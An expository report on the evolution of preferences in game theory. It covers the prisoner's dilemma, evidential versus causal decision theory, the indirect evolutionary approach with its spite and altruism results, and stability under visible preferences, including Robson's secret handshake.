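# Evolution of Preferences and Dispositions When Types Are Visible or Interactions Are Correlated

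## Games, fitness and two ways to compute an expected payoff

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how types of behaviour spread or die out in a population when the success of each type depends on what the others do. It began in biology. R. A. Fisher used this kind of reasoning in 1930 to explain why so many species produce males and females in about equal numbers, and John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the field's central concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy, into wide use with a 1973 paper on animal conflict. Social scientists and philosophers have since adopted the theory, often to study cultural change, where habits and norms spread by imitation much as genes spread by reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a longer history.

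The basic models share two assumptions. Players meet at random, so a cooperative individual is no more likely than a selfish one to meet a cooperative partner. Players also cannot see their partner's type. In *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, a survey of the economics literature, Alger and Weibull (2018) conclude that evolution tends to favour self-interest in a large population where both assumptions hold. Real populations often violate both. Relatives live close together and deal mostly with one another, and people who have known a neighbour for years adjust to his temper. Economists, biologists and philosophers have therefore asked what selection favours when either assumption fails. Their answers bear on an old philosophical dispute about whether a person making a decision may treat it as evidence of what someone else will do.

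### One prisoner's dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The game comes from an experiment in early 1950 in which Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. Many payoffs fit the story. *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 2022) uses the following ones, which will be the standard example from here on. Each entry is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

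| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 0.6 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0.9. Against a defector, defecting earns 0.6 and cooperating earns 0. Defection therefore *strictly dominates* cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. Its advantage is only 0.1 against a cooperator but 0.6 against a defector.

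A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. The only one in this game is mutual defection, where a player who switched to cooperation would get 0 instead of 0.6. Each player would get 0.9 if both cooperated, but either could then get 1 by defecting.

### What selection does when pairing is random

The payoffs in ordinary game theory represent what the players want, whereas in evolutionary game theory they represent *fitness*. Fitness is the objective payoff that determines how fast a type spreads: surviving offspring if the type is genetic, or the number of people who adopt it if it is cultural. What people want can differ from what increases their fitness. For example, a woman who shares her food with a neighbour may be getting what she wants while reducing her fitness. Much of the literature on the evolution of preferences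 studies such differences.

For the moment the types are as simple as possible. Some individuals always cooperate and others always defect, and nobody deliberates. The question is whether a population made up almost wholly of one type, the residents, can hold out against a few individuals of another type, the mutants. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, defined an *evolutionarily stable strategy* (ESS) as one such that, if the whole population adopts it, no mutant strategy can do better. The usual formal version is a little more demanding. Write π(x, y) for the fitness of an individual playing x against one playing y. Then x is an ESS if, for every other strategy y, one of two conditions holds:

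- π(x, x) > π(y, x), or
- π(x, x) = π(y, x) and π(x, y) > π(y, y).

The first condition settles most cases, because rare mutants nearly always meet residents and their success depends on how well they do against residents, while the second breaks ties. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, and 1 each otherwise. Everyone choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since a lone switch to A gains nothing. It is not an ESS, because two A-players earn 2 when they meet, so A can spread. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria, like this one, are not ESSs.

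In the standing game, defection meets the first condition because a defector among defectors earns 0.6, while a cooperator among them earns 0. Cooperation fails because a defector among cooperators earns 1, more than the 0.9 that cooperators earn with each other.

An ESS is a test applied to a population at rest. To see how a population moves, theorists most often use the *replicator equation*, which *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* gives in its simplest form:

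dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i, fᵢ is that type's average fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below.

Let x be the share of cooperators. Random pairing means that everyone, cooperator or defector, meets a cooperator with probability x. Average fitness is then

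- for cooperators, 0.9x
- for defectors, x + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.6 + 0.4x

Defectors earn 0.6 − 0.5x more than cooperators. This advantage shrinks from about 0.6 when cooperators are very rare to about 0.1 when nearly everyone cooperates, but it never reaches zero. Substituting both payoffs into the replicator equation gives dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(0.6 − 0.5x), which is negative for every mixed population, so the share of cooperators always declines.

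Cooperators can decline fast. If half the population cooperates at first, and each type's share is multiplied every generation by the ratio of its fitness to the average, cooperators fall from 50% to 36%, then to about 20%, 6% and under 1%. This assumes that fitness depends only on the game. A fixed payoff from the rest of life would slow the decline but not reverse it. In a population of cooperators each individual earns 0.9, while the defectors who replace them end up with 0.6, so selection leaves the average individual worse off.

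More generally, Akin proved in 1980 that in any symmetric two-player game the replicator equation drives every strictly dominated strategy towards extinction, provided that all strategies are present at the start. The equation cannot introduce a missing strategy, so a population with no defectors stays cooperative for ever. The same equation can describe imitation without genetic inheritance. Schlag showed in 1998 that a population follows it if each player occasionally looks at a random other player and copies one who earned more with a probability proportional to the difference. Under other learning rules, a dominated strategy can survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy, a slightly inferior copy of paper, which can survive indefinitely if players switch to whatever currently beats their own strategy. A claim about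 what "evolution" favours therefore always depends on an assumption about how types spread.

For the standing game, though, the key assumption is random pairing. The same x appears in both fitness lines because an individual's own type carries no information about the type it will meet.

### Max and Moritz

Now suppose the players reason about what to do. Max and Moritz, two people in Skyrms's discussion, face the standing game and probably choose alike. Suppose each is 90% confident that the other will do whatever he does. They have no contact and cannot influence each other. The payoffs now represent what each man wants. What should Max do?

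The standard advice is to maximise expected payoff, which is the sum of the payoffs in all possible situations, each multiplied by the probability of that situation. Two schools of decision theory disagree about which probability to use.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses the probability of each situation given that one performs the act in question. Conditional on Max's cooperating, Moritz cooperates with probability 0.9. Conditional on Max's defecting, Moritz defects with probability 0.9. So Max computes

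- cooperate: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81
- defect: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64

and cooperates.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. Max's choice has no effect on Moritz's, so the probability that Moritz cooperates has to be the same in both lines. If Max thinks it an even chance, he gets

- cooperate: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45
- defect: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

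and defects. Nothing hangs on the even chance. Any single probability used in both lines gives the same ranking, because defection dominates.

Conditional weights do not always lead to cooperation either. If q is the probability that the two choose alike, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only when 0.9q > (1 − q) + 0.6q, which requires q above 10/13 (about 0.77). At q = 0.7, an evidential reasoner would defect as well, because cooperating yields 0.63 and defecting yields 0.72.

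Causal decision theorists, like evidential ones, take account of how an act affects circumstances. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Both kinds of theorist reject this reasoning because studying raises her chance of passing, from 0.2 to 0.9 in the textbook's example. They disagree only when an act is a sign of something good that it does not help produce.

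The best-known case of that sort is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box holds £1,000. An opaque box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already guessed what you will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed you would take that box alone. If you trust the predictor to be right 95% of the time, the expected payoff using conditional probabilities is £950,000 for taking one box and £51,000 for taking both, so EDT favours taking one. CDT favours taking both, because the contents of the opaque box are already fixed and, whatever they are, the two boxes together hold £1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

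Philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years without agreeing. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave rich. Two-boxers reply that those people were lucky in the boxes they were given. They note that passengers in business class are richer than passengers in economy, but nobody thinks buying the more expensive ticket is the way to get rich. They add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would tell you to take both, whatever she saw. Some defenders of CDT grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the predictor responds to the disposition, but hold that the act of taking one box is still irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains this concession, which bears directly on evolution.

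Gibbard and Harper in 1978, and Lewis a year later, noticed that a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike, say Max and Moritz, is a Newcomb problem for each of them. For Max, Moritz's choice corresponds to the contents of the opaque box. Max's cooperation would be evidence that Moritz is cooperating too, but on the causal view that evidence gives Max no reason to cooperate.

The causal figures for Max, 0.45 and 0.8, equal the average fitnesses of cooperators and defectors in a randomly mixing population where half cooperate, because random pairing weights payoffs by unconditional probabilities. When pairing is not random, the weights are conditional probabilities instead, which is why Skyrms saw the framework of Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of EDT, as the right one for correlated evolutionary games. This does not settle whether selection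 in such a population favours individuals who reason evidentially or merely those who act as an evidential reasoner would.

### Being seen and meeting one's own kind

The two assumptions of the basic model fail in different ways, but the failures are easy to confuse because either one can allow cooperation to survive.

Under *observability*, pairing is still random, but players see each other's type before they act. Dominance compares payoffs within a column of the table, holding the other player's act fixed. When opponents respond to the type they see, a change of type can move a player from one column to the other. If opponents cooperate with anyone who appears to be the type that cooperates in return, and defect against everyone else, a visible cooperator earns 0.9 and a visible defector 0.6. Cooperation then spreads even though it is still the dominated act. Here the player's type causally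 affects the opponent's behaviour. A player could exploit this by displaying the sign of a cooperator and then defecting, which would earn 1.

Visibility affects payoffs only if somebody's behaviour depends on what they see. If the residents defect against everybody, a cooperator they can recognise earns 0, just as an unrecognised one would. In games other than the prisoner's dilemma, even wholly selfish residents readily respond to what they see, because their best action depends on the opponent's.

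*Correlation* can favor cooperators even when types are hidden and everyone plays a fixed strategy, if individuals meet their own type more often than they would by chance. In a population split evenly between the two types, where individuals meet their own type nine times in ten, cooperators average 0.81 and defectors 0.64. These are the same as Max's evidential figures, but here they measure fitness. Cooperators do better because they meet other cooperators more often, which puts them in the left-hand column, and not because they persuade or reward anyone.

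Kinship can make carriers of the same trait meet more often than they would under random pairing. A new inherited trait appears in one individual, some of its carriers in the next generations are siblings and then cousins, and relatives interact with one another more than strangers do. Under random pairing, the chance that a mutant meets another mutant falls to zero as mutants become rare, but with relatedness it approaches some number r, which may be well above zero (Alger 2023, *Evolutionarily stable preferences*). Geography can have a similar effect. In the early 1990s, Nowak and May placed cooperators and defectors on a grid where each played only with its neighbours. When exploiting a cooperator yielded a payoff of 2.8, against 1.1 for mutual cooperation, defectors took over within a few generations. When it yielded 1.2, the two types coexisted, even though defection was the dominant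 strategy in both cases.

The two routes differ most clearly in how a rare mutant gains. A rare altruist in a large, randomly mixing population has almost no chance of meeting another altruist. Alger and Weibull stress that if altruism still spreads when preferences are visible, it does so because selfish residents treat altruists differently from how they treat each other. When interactions are correlated, a mutant can do well even if residents treat it like everyone else, because it meets other mutants.

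In practice, visible types and correlated interactions often occur together. Siblings, for example, are likely to share a type, and after years of living together they also know each other's character. When individuals can see types and choose their partners, visibility produces the correlation. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) studies this case and finds that the successful preference combines a taste for partners of one's own type with a concern for efficiency, so its carriers pair with each other and play efficiently. When players cannot see types clearly, the taste for one's own type has to be stronger, because sorting is harder and individuals need more reason to attempt it.

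## Why a visible preference can pay even when it departs from fitness

In the basic model, selection acts directly on behaviour: a cooperator is an individual who cooperates, whoever the partner is. People want things, form a view of what others will do, and then choose. The *indirect evolutionary approach* allows for this by letting selection act on what people want. Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt, in *From Teleology to Evolution*, describe it as a model with two payoff functions for each player, a subjective one that drives choice and an objective one that drives selection. Such a model runs in a loop:

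1. Individuals acquire preferences, either genetically or by taking parents and peers as models.
2. Pairs of individuals meet and play a Nash equilibrium, with gains judged by their own preferences.
3. Their actions determine their fitness.
4. Preferences whose carriers have higher fitness become more common, and the loop starts again with the changed population.

When preferences are visible, others may treat someone better because of a preference that departs from fitness, and this can raise that person's fitness by more than the preference leads them to give up. If the other player's behaviour were fixed, the advantage would go to someone who wants exactly what raises fitness, because that person never knowingly gives up fitness.

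### Threats that nobody has to carry out

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, trace the idea back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 discussed the value of being committed to a decision rule. A threat works only if the other side expects the person making it to follow through. Someone who cares only about money will not follow through when doing so costs money, and an opponent who knows this can ignore the threat. A vindictive person would follow through anyway, so an opponent who knows this may give in before the threat has to be carried out.

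Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned this into an evolutionary model in 1992, using the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum, and a responder either accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but real responders often refuse. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, cite pooled results from three experimental studies in which 43% of proposers offered an equal split and responders rejected more than half of the offers below a quarter of the sum.

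Huck and Oechssler's simplified game makes Güth and Yaari's explanation easy to follow. A proposer divides a sum of 2 by offering the responder either an equal share of 1 or a small amount ε, say 0.2. Ordinary responders accept either offer. Revengeful responders accept the equal split but reject the unfair offer, because the satisfaction of rejecting it outweighs the 0.2 they lose. This satisfaction affects their behavior but not their fitness, which depends only on how much of the sum they receive. Everyone plays both roles, and the two types behave alike as proposers.

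Suppose that proposers can see which type they face. A proposer facing an ordinary responder makes the unfair offer and keeps 1.8. A proposer facing a revengeful responder would get nothing from the unfair offer and so splits the sum equally. Revengeful responders therefore receive 1 and ordinary responders 0.2. The revengeful type has this advantage even when it is very rare, so it spreads. Its members never have to reject an offer, so their taste for revenge never lowers their payoff. Noeske (2011) points out in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs* that Güth and Yaari's players take no satisfaction in proposing a fair division, and do so because they expect an unfair one to be rejected.

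Huck and Oechssler doubt that proposers can usually tell the types apart, since every responder would like to look revengeful. If proposers know only how common each type is, a rare revengeful responder gets the unfair offer, rejects it, and ends up with 0 instead of 0.2. In a large population, nothing offsets this loss. Revenge can still spread in a population with fewer than 2/ε members (ten in this example), because the proposer loses 1.8 from each rejection and the responder only 0.2, which improves the responder's relative position when competitors are few.

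A visible conscience can raise fitness in the same way. Brennan, Güth and Kliemt (1997), in *Trust in the Shadow of the Courts*, study a game in which a first mover decides whether to trust a second mover. If the first mover does not trust, both get s. If the first mover trusts, the second mover can reward the trust, which gives both r, or exploit it, which gives the second mover 1 and the first mover 0. With s = 0.4 and r = 0.8, a second mover who cares only about fitness exploits trust. A first mover who expects this does not trust, so both get 0.4. Some second movers have a conscience that makes exploiting so unpleasant that they prefer to reward. When first movers can see who has a conscience, they trust only those players. Second movers with a conscience then get 0.8 while the others get 0.4, so players with a conscience take over the population.

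When conscience is invisible, first movers can only go by how common it is. With these payoffs, they trust if more than half of the population has a conscience. Exploiters then get 1 while the trustworthy get 0.8, so the trustworthy share falls to a half. Below a half, first movers stop trusting and both types earn the same, except when a first mover trusts by mistake, which gives exploiters a small advantage. Brennan and colleagues conclude that such mistakes eventually drive the trustworthy share to zero.

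### Two people fishing in one lake

In both of these games one player moves first and responds to what the other would do later. Alger works through an example in which the players choose at the same time and the commitment is harder to see. Two people fish in the same lake. If one of them puts in effort x and the other effort y, the fitness of the one who chose x is

w(x, y) = (10 − y/2)x − x²

The first term is the benefit from fishing, which falls as the other person's effort rises because fewer fish are left. The second is the cost of one's own effort.

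A player who cares only about fitness chooses the x that maximises this expression. Setting its derivative to zero gives 10 − y/2 − 2x = 0, or x = 5 − y/4. When both players maximise fitness, the only equilibrium is for each to exert effort 4, and each gets (10 − 2) × 4 − 16 = 16.

Now a spiteful mutant enters the population. She maximises her own fitness minus half of the other player's. When the resident she meets puts in x, each additional unit of her effort lowers his fitness by x/2, and she counts half of that as a gain. Her best effort is therefore y = 5 − x/8, which exceeds what a fitness-maximiser would choose against the same opponent. His is still x = 5 − y/4. Solving the two equations together gives

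- mutant's effort: y = 140/31, about 4.52
- resident's effort: x = 120/31, about 3.87

Her fitness is about 16.02, slightly more than the 16 that residents get with each other. His is about 14.98.

She gains only because he fishes less. If he had stayed at 4, her effort of 4.52 would have given her 15.73, which is 0.27 less than she would get from fishing 4, the best reply to 4. But her extra fishing leaves fewer fish for him and makes his effort less worthwhile, so he cuts back by 0.13, which raises her payoff by 0.29. If her spite were hidden, he would keep fishing 4, since nearly everyone he meets is an ordinary resident. She would then fish 4.5 and get 15.75, and her type would die out.

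He does not need to observe her preferences directly for this to work. Suppose they fish together repeatedly and each responds to the other's last choice. She answers his 4 with 4.5, he cuts back to 3.875, she goes up to 4.516, and he goes down to about 3.871. After two rounds they are almost at the equilibrium, though real players may not adjust this way. Alger notes a close parallel in biology, where John McNamara and colleagues have modelled the evolution of "negotiation rules" for how an animal responds to its partner's previous effort. With suitable parameters, those rules give the same responses as altruistic or spiteful preferences do in this game.

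Two spiteful people do worse together, each fishing about 4.44 and getting 14.81. The table below shows the row player's fitness for each pairing of types.

| | Against a fitness-maximiser | Against a spiteful player |
|---|---|---|
| **Fitness-maximiser** | 16 | 14.98 |
| **Spiteful player** | 16.02 | 14.81 |

Spiteful mutants do poorly against each other, but they can still invade because they hardly ever meet while they are rare. These meetings matter more as the mutants become more common. If the population contained only spiteful players and fitness-maximisers, the spiteful players would do better while they made up less than about 13% of it and worse above that, so their share would settle near 13%. Average fitness would then be about 15.87 for both types, below the 16 that everyone had before the mutants appeared.

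### Why fitness-maximisers lose ground in most games

A gain of 0.02 may look like an accident of the numbers. To see why it isn't, let the mutant fish any amount d above 4. The resident's best reply falls by d/4, and her fitness becomes

16 − d² + (d/2 + d²/8)

where −d² is the direct cost of departing from the best reply and the bracket is what she gains from his retreat. For small d the gain is far larger than the cost. At d = 0.1 she loses 0.01 directly and gains about 0.05. The direct cost is small because fitness is nearly flat around its maximum, whereas the opponent's response is roughly proportional to d. The mutant in the example came close to overdoing it: extra effort pays only up to d = 4/7, about 0.57, and hers was 0.52. A mutant who put a weight of less than about −0.56 on the other's fitness would fish so much that she would do worse than the residents. Milder spite does better.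 With a weight of −0.2 she would get about 16.07.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that this pattern is the normal one. They consider families of distortions whose degree can be positive, negative or zero. One family runs from spite to altruism, with fitness-maximisers at zero. For almost every combination of a game and a family of distortions, some degree other than zero gives a player higher fitness against an undistorted opponent than zero does. In these cases, selection that makes fitter types grow faster never leads to a population of fitness-maximisers alone. "Almost every" means that a combination drawn at random has probability zero of being an exception. One exception is a lake with so many fish that neither person's effort affects how much the other wants to fish.

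The theorem needs several conditions:

- Players see each other's preferences and play the resulting equilibrium.
- They choose from a continuous range of actions, with smooth payoffs, and the equilibrium does not lie at the edge of the range.
- Types of every degree are present at the start.

The second condition excludes the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report. Suppose a player in that game gives the other player's payoff a weight of 5%. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 0.9 + 0.045 = 0.945 to her and defecting is worth 1, so she defects. She also defects against a defector. Her slight altruism doesn't change what she does, so it gives others no reason to treat her differently. The argument about small distortions therefore doesn't apply to this game, though large distortions may still matter. For games with finitely many actions, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and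 Okan Yilankaya used a different argument to show that fully visible preferences are stable only if they lead to efficient play.

The theorem rules out universal fitness-maximisation as the population's end point, but it does not establish whether altruism or spite will replace it. Heifetz and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies outside evolution. In almost any such game, a person can gain by hiring a representative with different preferences, provided that the opponent knows about them. For example, a company owner who wants only profit may earn more by hiring a manager who enjoys taking customers from rivals.

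### When spite wins and when altruism does

The direction of the distortion depends on how one player's action changes the other's best action. In the lake example, more fishing by one person makes fishing less worthwhile for the other. Economists call such actions *strategic substitutes*. Actions are *strategic complements* if more effort by one player makes effort more worthwhile for the other, as when two people carry a heavy table and neither can do much alone.

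Alger's general form of the fishing game covers both cases. Fitness is (10 + ky)x − x², where k lies between −1 and 1. Efforts are substitutes if k is negative and complements if it is positive, and the lake has k = −1/2. A player with weight α on the other's fitness maximises w(x, y) + α·w(y, x), so α is positive for an altruist and negative for a spiteful player. Helmut Bester and Güth, who introduced this model in 1998, allowed only weights from 0 to 1 and so could not have found spite. Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov later allowed negative weights. If any weight can arise, the one that no rare mutant with another weight can displace is

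α* = k/(2 − k)

which always has the same sign as k. For the lake it is −1/5. For a team with k = 1/2 it is 1/3. The following table compares the two.

| | Lake (k = −1/2) | Team (k = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable weight on the other's fitness** | −1/5 | 1/3 |
| **Effort of two fitness-maximisers** | 4 | 6.67 |
| **Effort of two players with the stable weight** | 4.17 | 7.5 |
| **Fitness of two fitness-maximisers** | 16 | 44.4 |
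| **Fitness of two players with the stable weight** | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| **Highest fitness if both put in the same effort** | 16.7 | 50 |

In the team, selection makes people kinder and better off. An altruist works harder because she cares about her partner's success, and she benefits when her partner responds by working harder too. In the lake, the same process makes people nastier and worse off. Both already fish too much, and spite makes them fish more.

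In both the lake and the team, the stable weight on the other player's fitness equals the change in that player's effort when one's own effort rises by one unit. In a lake where everyone has a weight of −1/5, each extra unit of effort by one person makes the other cut back by 1/5 of a unit. A fitness-maximiser who could commit to an effort in advance would allow for this cutback and fish a little more than if she took the other's effort as given. A spiteful player does take the other's effort as given, but her dislike of his success leads her to choose exactly the same effort as the fitness-maximiser who commits. In the team, each extra unit of effort brings an extra 1/3 of a unit from the partner, and a weight of 1/3 on the partner's fitness leads to the effort that a fitness-maximiser would commit to.

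Alger reports that she and Weibull extended the result to any symmetric game with smooth payoffs and a single equilibrium for each pair of players, so long as each player's action affects the other's fitness. Stable weights are negative when actions are substitutes and positive when they are complements. Spite can therefore arise even without competition for a shared resource. If two neighbours maintain a path and each does less when the other does more, a visibly unhelpful neighbour benefits because the other will do more of the work. Alger considers it a testable prediction that people whose ancestors mostly depended on teamwork should be more willing to sacrifice their own fitness to help others than people whose ancestors competed for the same resources. A test would have to establish which kind of interaction mattered most in a population's past, and most societies have had plenty of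 both.

Altruism and spite are also only one family among many. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz and colleagues give a rule for the direction that selection takes with other traits in smooth symmetric games. It multiplies three signs:

- plus if more effort by the opponent helps the player, minus if it hurts
- plus if more effort by the player makes the opponent want to do more, minus if less
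- plus if the trait makes the player do more, minus if less

If the product of the signs is positive, selection favours the trait, and if it is negative, selection favours the trait's opposite. An altruist does more of what helps the other player and less of what hurts. In a symmetric game, each player's action affects the other in the same direction, so two of the signs always match and their product is positive. The result then depends only on how the opponent responds, so selection favours altruism when the players' actions are complements and its opposite when they are substitutes.

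Overconfident people, who overestimate what each unit of effort will bring them but have no feelings about one another, put in more effort. The signs are minus, minus and plus in the lake and all plus in the team, so selection favours overconfidence in both. For the lake, a formula in Heifetz and colleagues' work on distortions gives a stable error of about 0.53, which means people act as if the 10 in their fitness function were 10.53. Each then puts in an effort of 4.21 and gets 15.5, much as in the spiteful population. The error survives even if players observe it with bounded random noise. Spite and overconfidence are different states of mind, but when others can see them, both commit a person to fishing more, and the other person responds by fishing less. In the trust game, a visible conscience benefits its owner because it makes others willing to trust them. Selection favours visible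 commitments that change other people's behaviour to one's own advantage, and whether those commitments are kind depends on the game.

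## Which outcomes are stable when preferences are fully, partly or never visible

A fishing population in which everyone puts a weight of −1/5 on the other person's fitness can resist a mutant with any other weight. Each member gets 15.6, although two people who both put in an effort of 3.33 would each get 16.7. This inefficient outcome looks stable because the model lets mutants differ only in this weight. If mutants could have any preference, one might fish like a resident when she meets a resident and put in 3.33 when she meets her own kind. She would do as well as the residents in nearly every match and better in the rest. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticises earlier models for restricting the range of preferences, which leaves out the mutants most likely to upset an inefficient population.

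Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, removed the restriction and varied how visible preferences are. They found that only efficient outcomes can be stable when everyone sees everyone's preferences, and only Nash equilibria of the fitness game can be stable when nobody does. Even a very small chance of seeing another player's preferences can destabilize an outcome that is stable when preferences are never visible.

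### A model that allows every preference over outcomes

The model starts from a symmetric two-player game with a finite number of actions. A preference is any assignment of numbers to the possible outcomes, so in the prisoner's dilemma it consists of four numbers, one for each cell of the table. This definition covers altruists, spiteful people, fitness-maximisers and people who don't care what happens. It excludes people whose liking for an outcome depends on who the other player is.

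Players meet in random pairs. Before acting, each sees the other's preferences with probability p, independently of whether the other sees hers. So both see each other's preferences with probability p², neither does with probability (1 − p)², and otherwise only one does. A player who doesn't see the other's preferences still knows how common each type is in the population. The two then play an equilibrium, in which each does what is best by her own preferences, given what she has seen and a correct expectation of how others behave.

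A population is stable if it meets two conditions:

- Balance: all the types in it have the same average fitness.
- Resistance to small entries: if a small enough group of mutants with any one new preference enters, play can stay close to what it was, and whenever it does, the mutants do no better than the residents.

An outcome is stable if some stable population produces it. Mutants who behave exactly like the residents have the same fitness and can remain in a stable population. Preferences can therefore drift while behaviour remains the same, and the results below are mostly about behaviour.

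### The secret handshake

The argument for efficiency goes back to a mutant that Arthur Robson described in 1990. A coordination game shows how it works. The entries are again the row player's fitness.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 0 |
| **B** | 5 | 2 |

Everyone would be best off if everyone played A, which would give each player 6. But a population of B-players is evolutionarily stable, since a B-player among them gets 2 and an A-player gets 0. If strategies are fixed and pairing is random, A does better than B only when more than two-thirds of the population already play it, so a few A-players die out and the remaining players continue to get 2 each.

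Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, gave the mutants a costless signal and the ability to respond to it. They play A with anyone who shows the signal and B with everyone else. They get 2 against residents, as residents do, and 6 against each other. If they make up 1% of the population, they average 2.04, while residents average 2. Robson named this the secret handshake and showed that it can destroy any evolutionarily stable strategy that has a lower payoff than another. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the handshake produces only temporary cooperation, because a mimic who shows the signal and then defects does better still. If the same players repeat the dilemma, Robson argued, the handshake makes cooperation ultimately inevitable.

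In Dekel and colleagues' model there is no separate signal, because the preference itself is visible. Their theorem for p = 1 is that a stable outcome must be efficient: no other strategy would give two players higher fitness if both used it. To see why, suppose that all residents have the same preference and play some strategy σ with each other, and that both players would have higher fitness if they played σ* instead. Now add mutants who are indifferent between all outcomes. Since a mutant doesn't care what happens, any action is a best reply for her. The following is then an equilibrium:

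1. Residents play σ with each other, as before.
2. A mutant who meets a resident plays σ. The resident sees that she is a mutant but expects σ from her, and σ is still his best reply.
3. Two mutants who meet play σ*.

Let ε be the mutants' share of the population and π(σ, σ) the fitness of a player when both play σ. Residents get π(σ, σ) from every match. Mutants get

(1 − ε)π(σ, σ) + επ(σ*, σ*)

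which is larger for any ε above zero. The residents have not changed how they treat each other, so play has stayed close to what it was, and the population fails the second condition. If the residents are of several types, the mutants can copy one of those types against everybody except their own kind.

Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, note that this handshake is not really secret, since the residents recognise the mutants. The residents care only about outcomes, and a mutant who plays σ gives them the same outcomes as a resident would, so they don't react.

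The proof's weak point is that nothing compels the mutants to play σ* with each other. A mutant willing to play σ against residents must regard σ as a best reply to σ, so two such mutants could also play σ with each other and gain nothing. No preference over outcomes can rule this out. The theorem avoids this problem by requiring residents to resist invasion in every nearby equilibrium, including the one most favourable to the mutants. *Equilibrium selection and the dynamic evolution of preferences* instead follows the population over time with the replicator equation. In that model, whether stability implies efficiency is indeterminate unless a rule specifies which equilibrium people play. The theorem is best read as showing that an inefficient population is vulnerable, not as predicting that it will collapse.

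Simulations suggest that a population can escape a bad equilibrium even without a secret handshake. Bernard, Bredeche and André (2020), in *Indirect genetic effects allow escape from the inefficient equilibrium*, evolved simulated robots in a coordination problem. The population got stuck at the inefficient equilibrium in a simple version, but escaped it in a more realistic one where the robots evolved to adjust to one another during the interaction. When robots adjust in this way, a mutation that changes one robot's behaviour also changes its partner's, so a mutant that tries the better option no longer has to try it alone.

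An efficient outcome is stable if it is also a *strict* equilibrium, one in which any player who switched alone would get a lower payoff. Everyone playing A in the coordination game is an example. If the residents prefer A whatever the other player does, a mutant can get at most 6 against either residents or other mutants, for every value of p.

### Why cooperation needs a very unusual preference

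Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is efficient but not an equilibrium in terms of fitness. Only the residents' preferences can make it stable, and most candidate preferences do not.

People who always prefer to cooperate fail at once, because they would cooperate with a defector even if they recognised her. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a related problem in a population of selfish people and conditional cooperators who can adopt an AI system that visibly commits them to moral behaviour. The conditional cooperators make this commitment valuable. But in every mixed population where conditional cooperators are common enough to sustain adoption, selfish people have higher fitness, so the technology selects against the preferences that make it valuable.

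Conditional cooperators in Dekel and colleagues' model are harder to exploit. Suppose the residents prefer to cooperate as long as the other player is at least 90% likely to do so. A mutant who always defected would meet defection and get 0.6. A mutant who defects only 10% of the time stays within the residents' tolerance, so they cooperate, and she gets

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91

against the residents' 0.9. Lowering the tolerance to 1% or 0.1% leaves a smaller gain, but still a gain. (An indifferent mutant is willing to defect with whatever small probability is called for.)

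Only a player who tolerates no risk of defection is safe. She cooperates if the other player is certain to cooperate, and otherwise defects. This requires her to be exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting when the other player is sure to cooperate, and to prefer defecting when the other player defects. If she strictly preferred to cooperate with a certain cooperator, she would still cooperate when the risk of defection was small enough. A population of such players can cooperate stably at p = 1, because a mutant who ever defects against them gets at most 0.6, and one who never does gets at most 0.9.

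This works only when p is exactly 1. Suppose p is 0.99 and a few mutants enter who always defect. In one match in a hundred, a resident can't see whom she is facing. Her opponent is almost certainly another resident, but the chance of meeting a defector is enough to make her defect. A resident who does see that she is facing another resident also defects, because there is a 1% chance that the other hasn't seen her and will defect. Cooperation collapses throughout the population, which violates the condition that play stay close to what it was.

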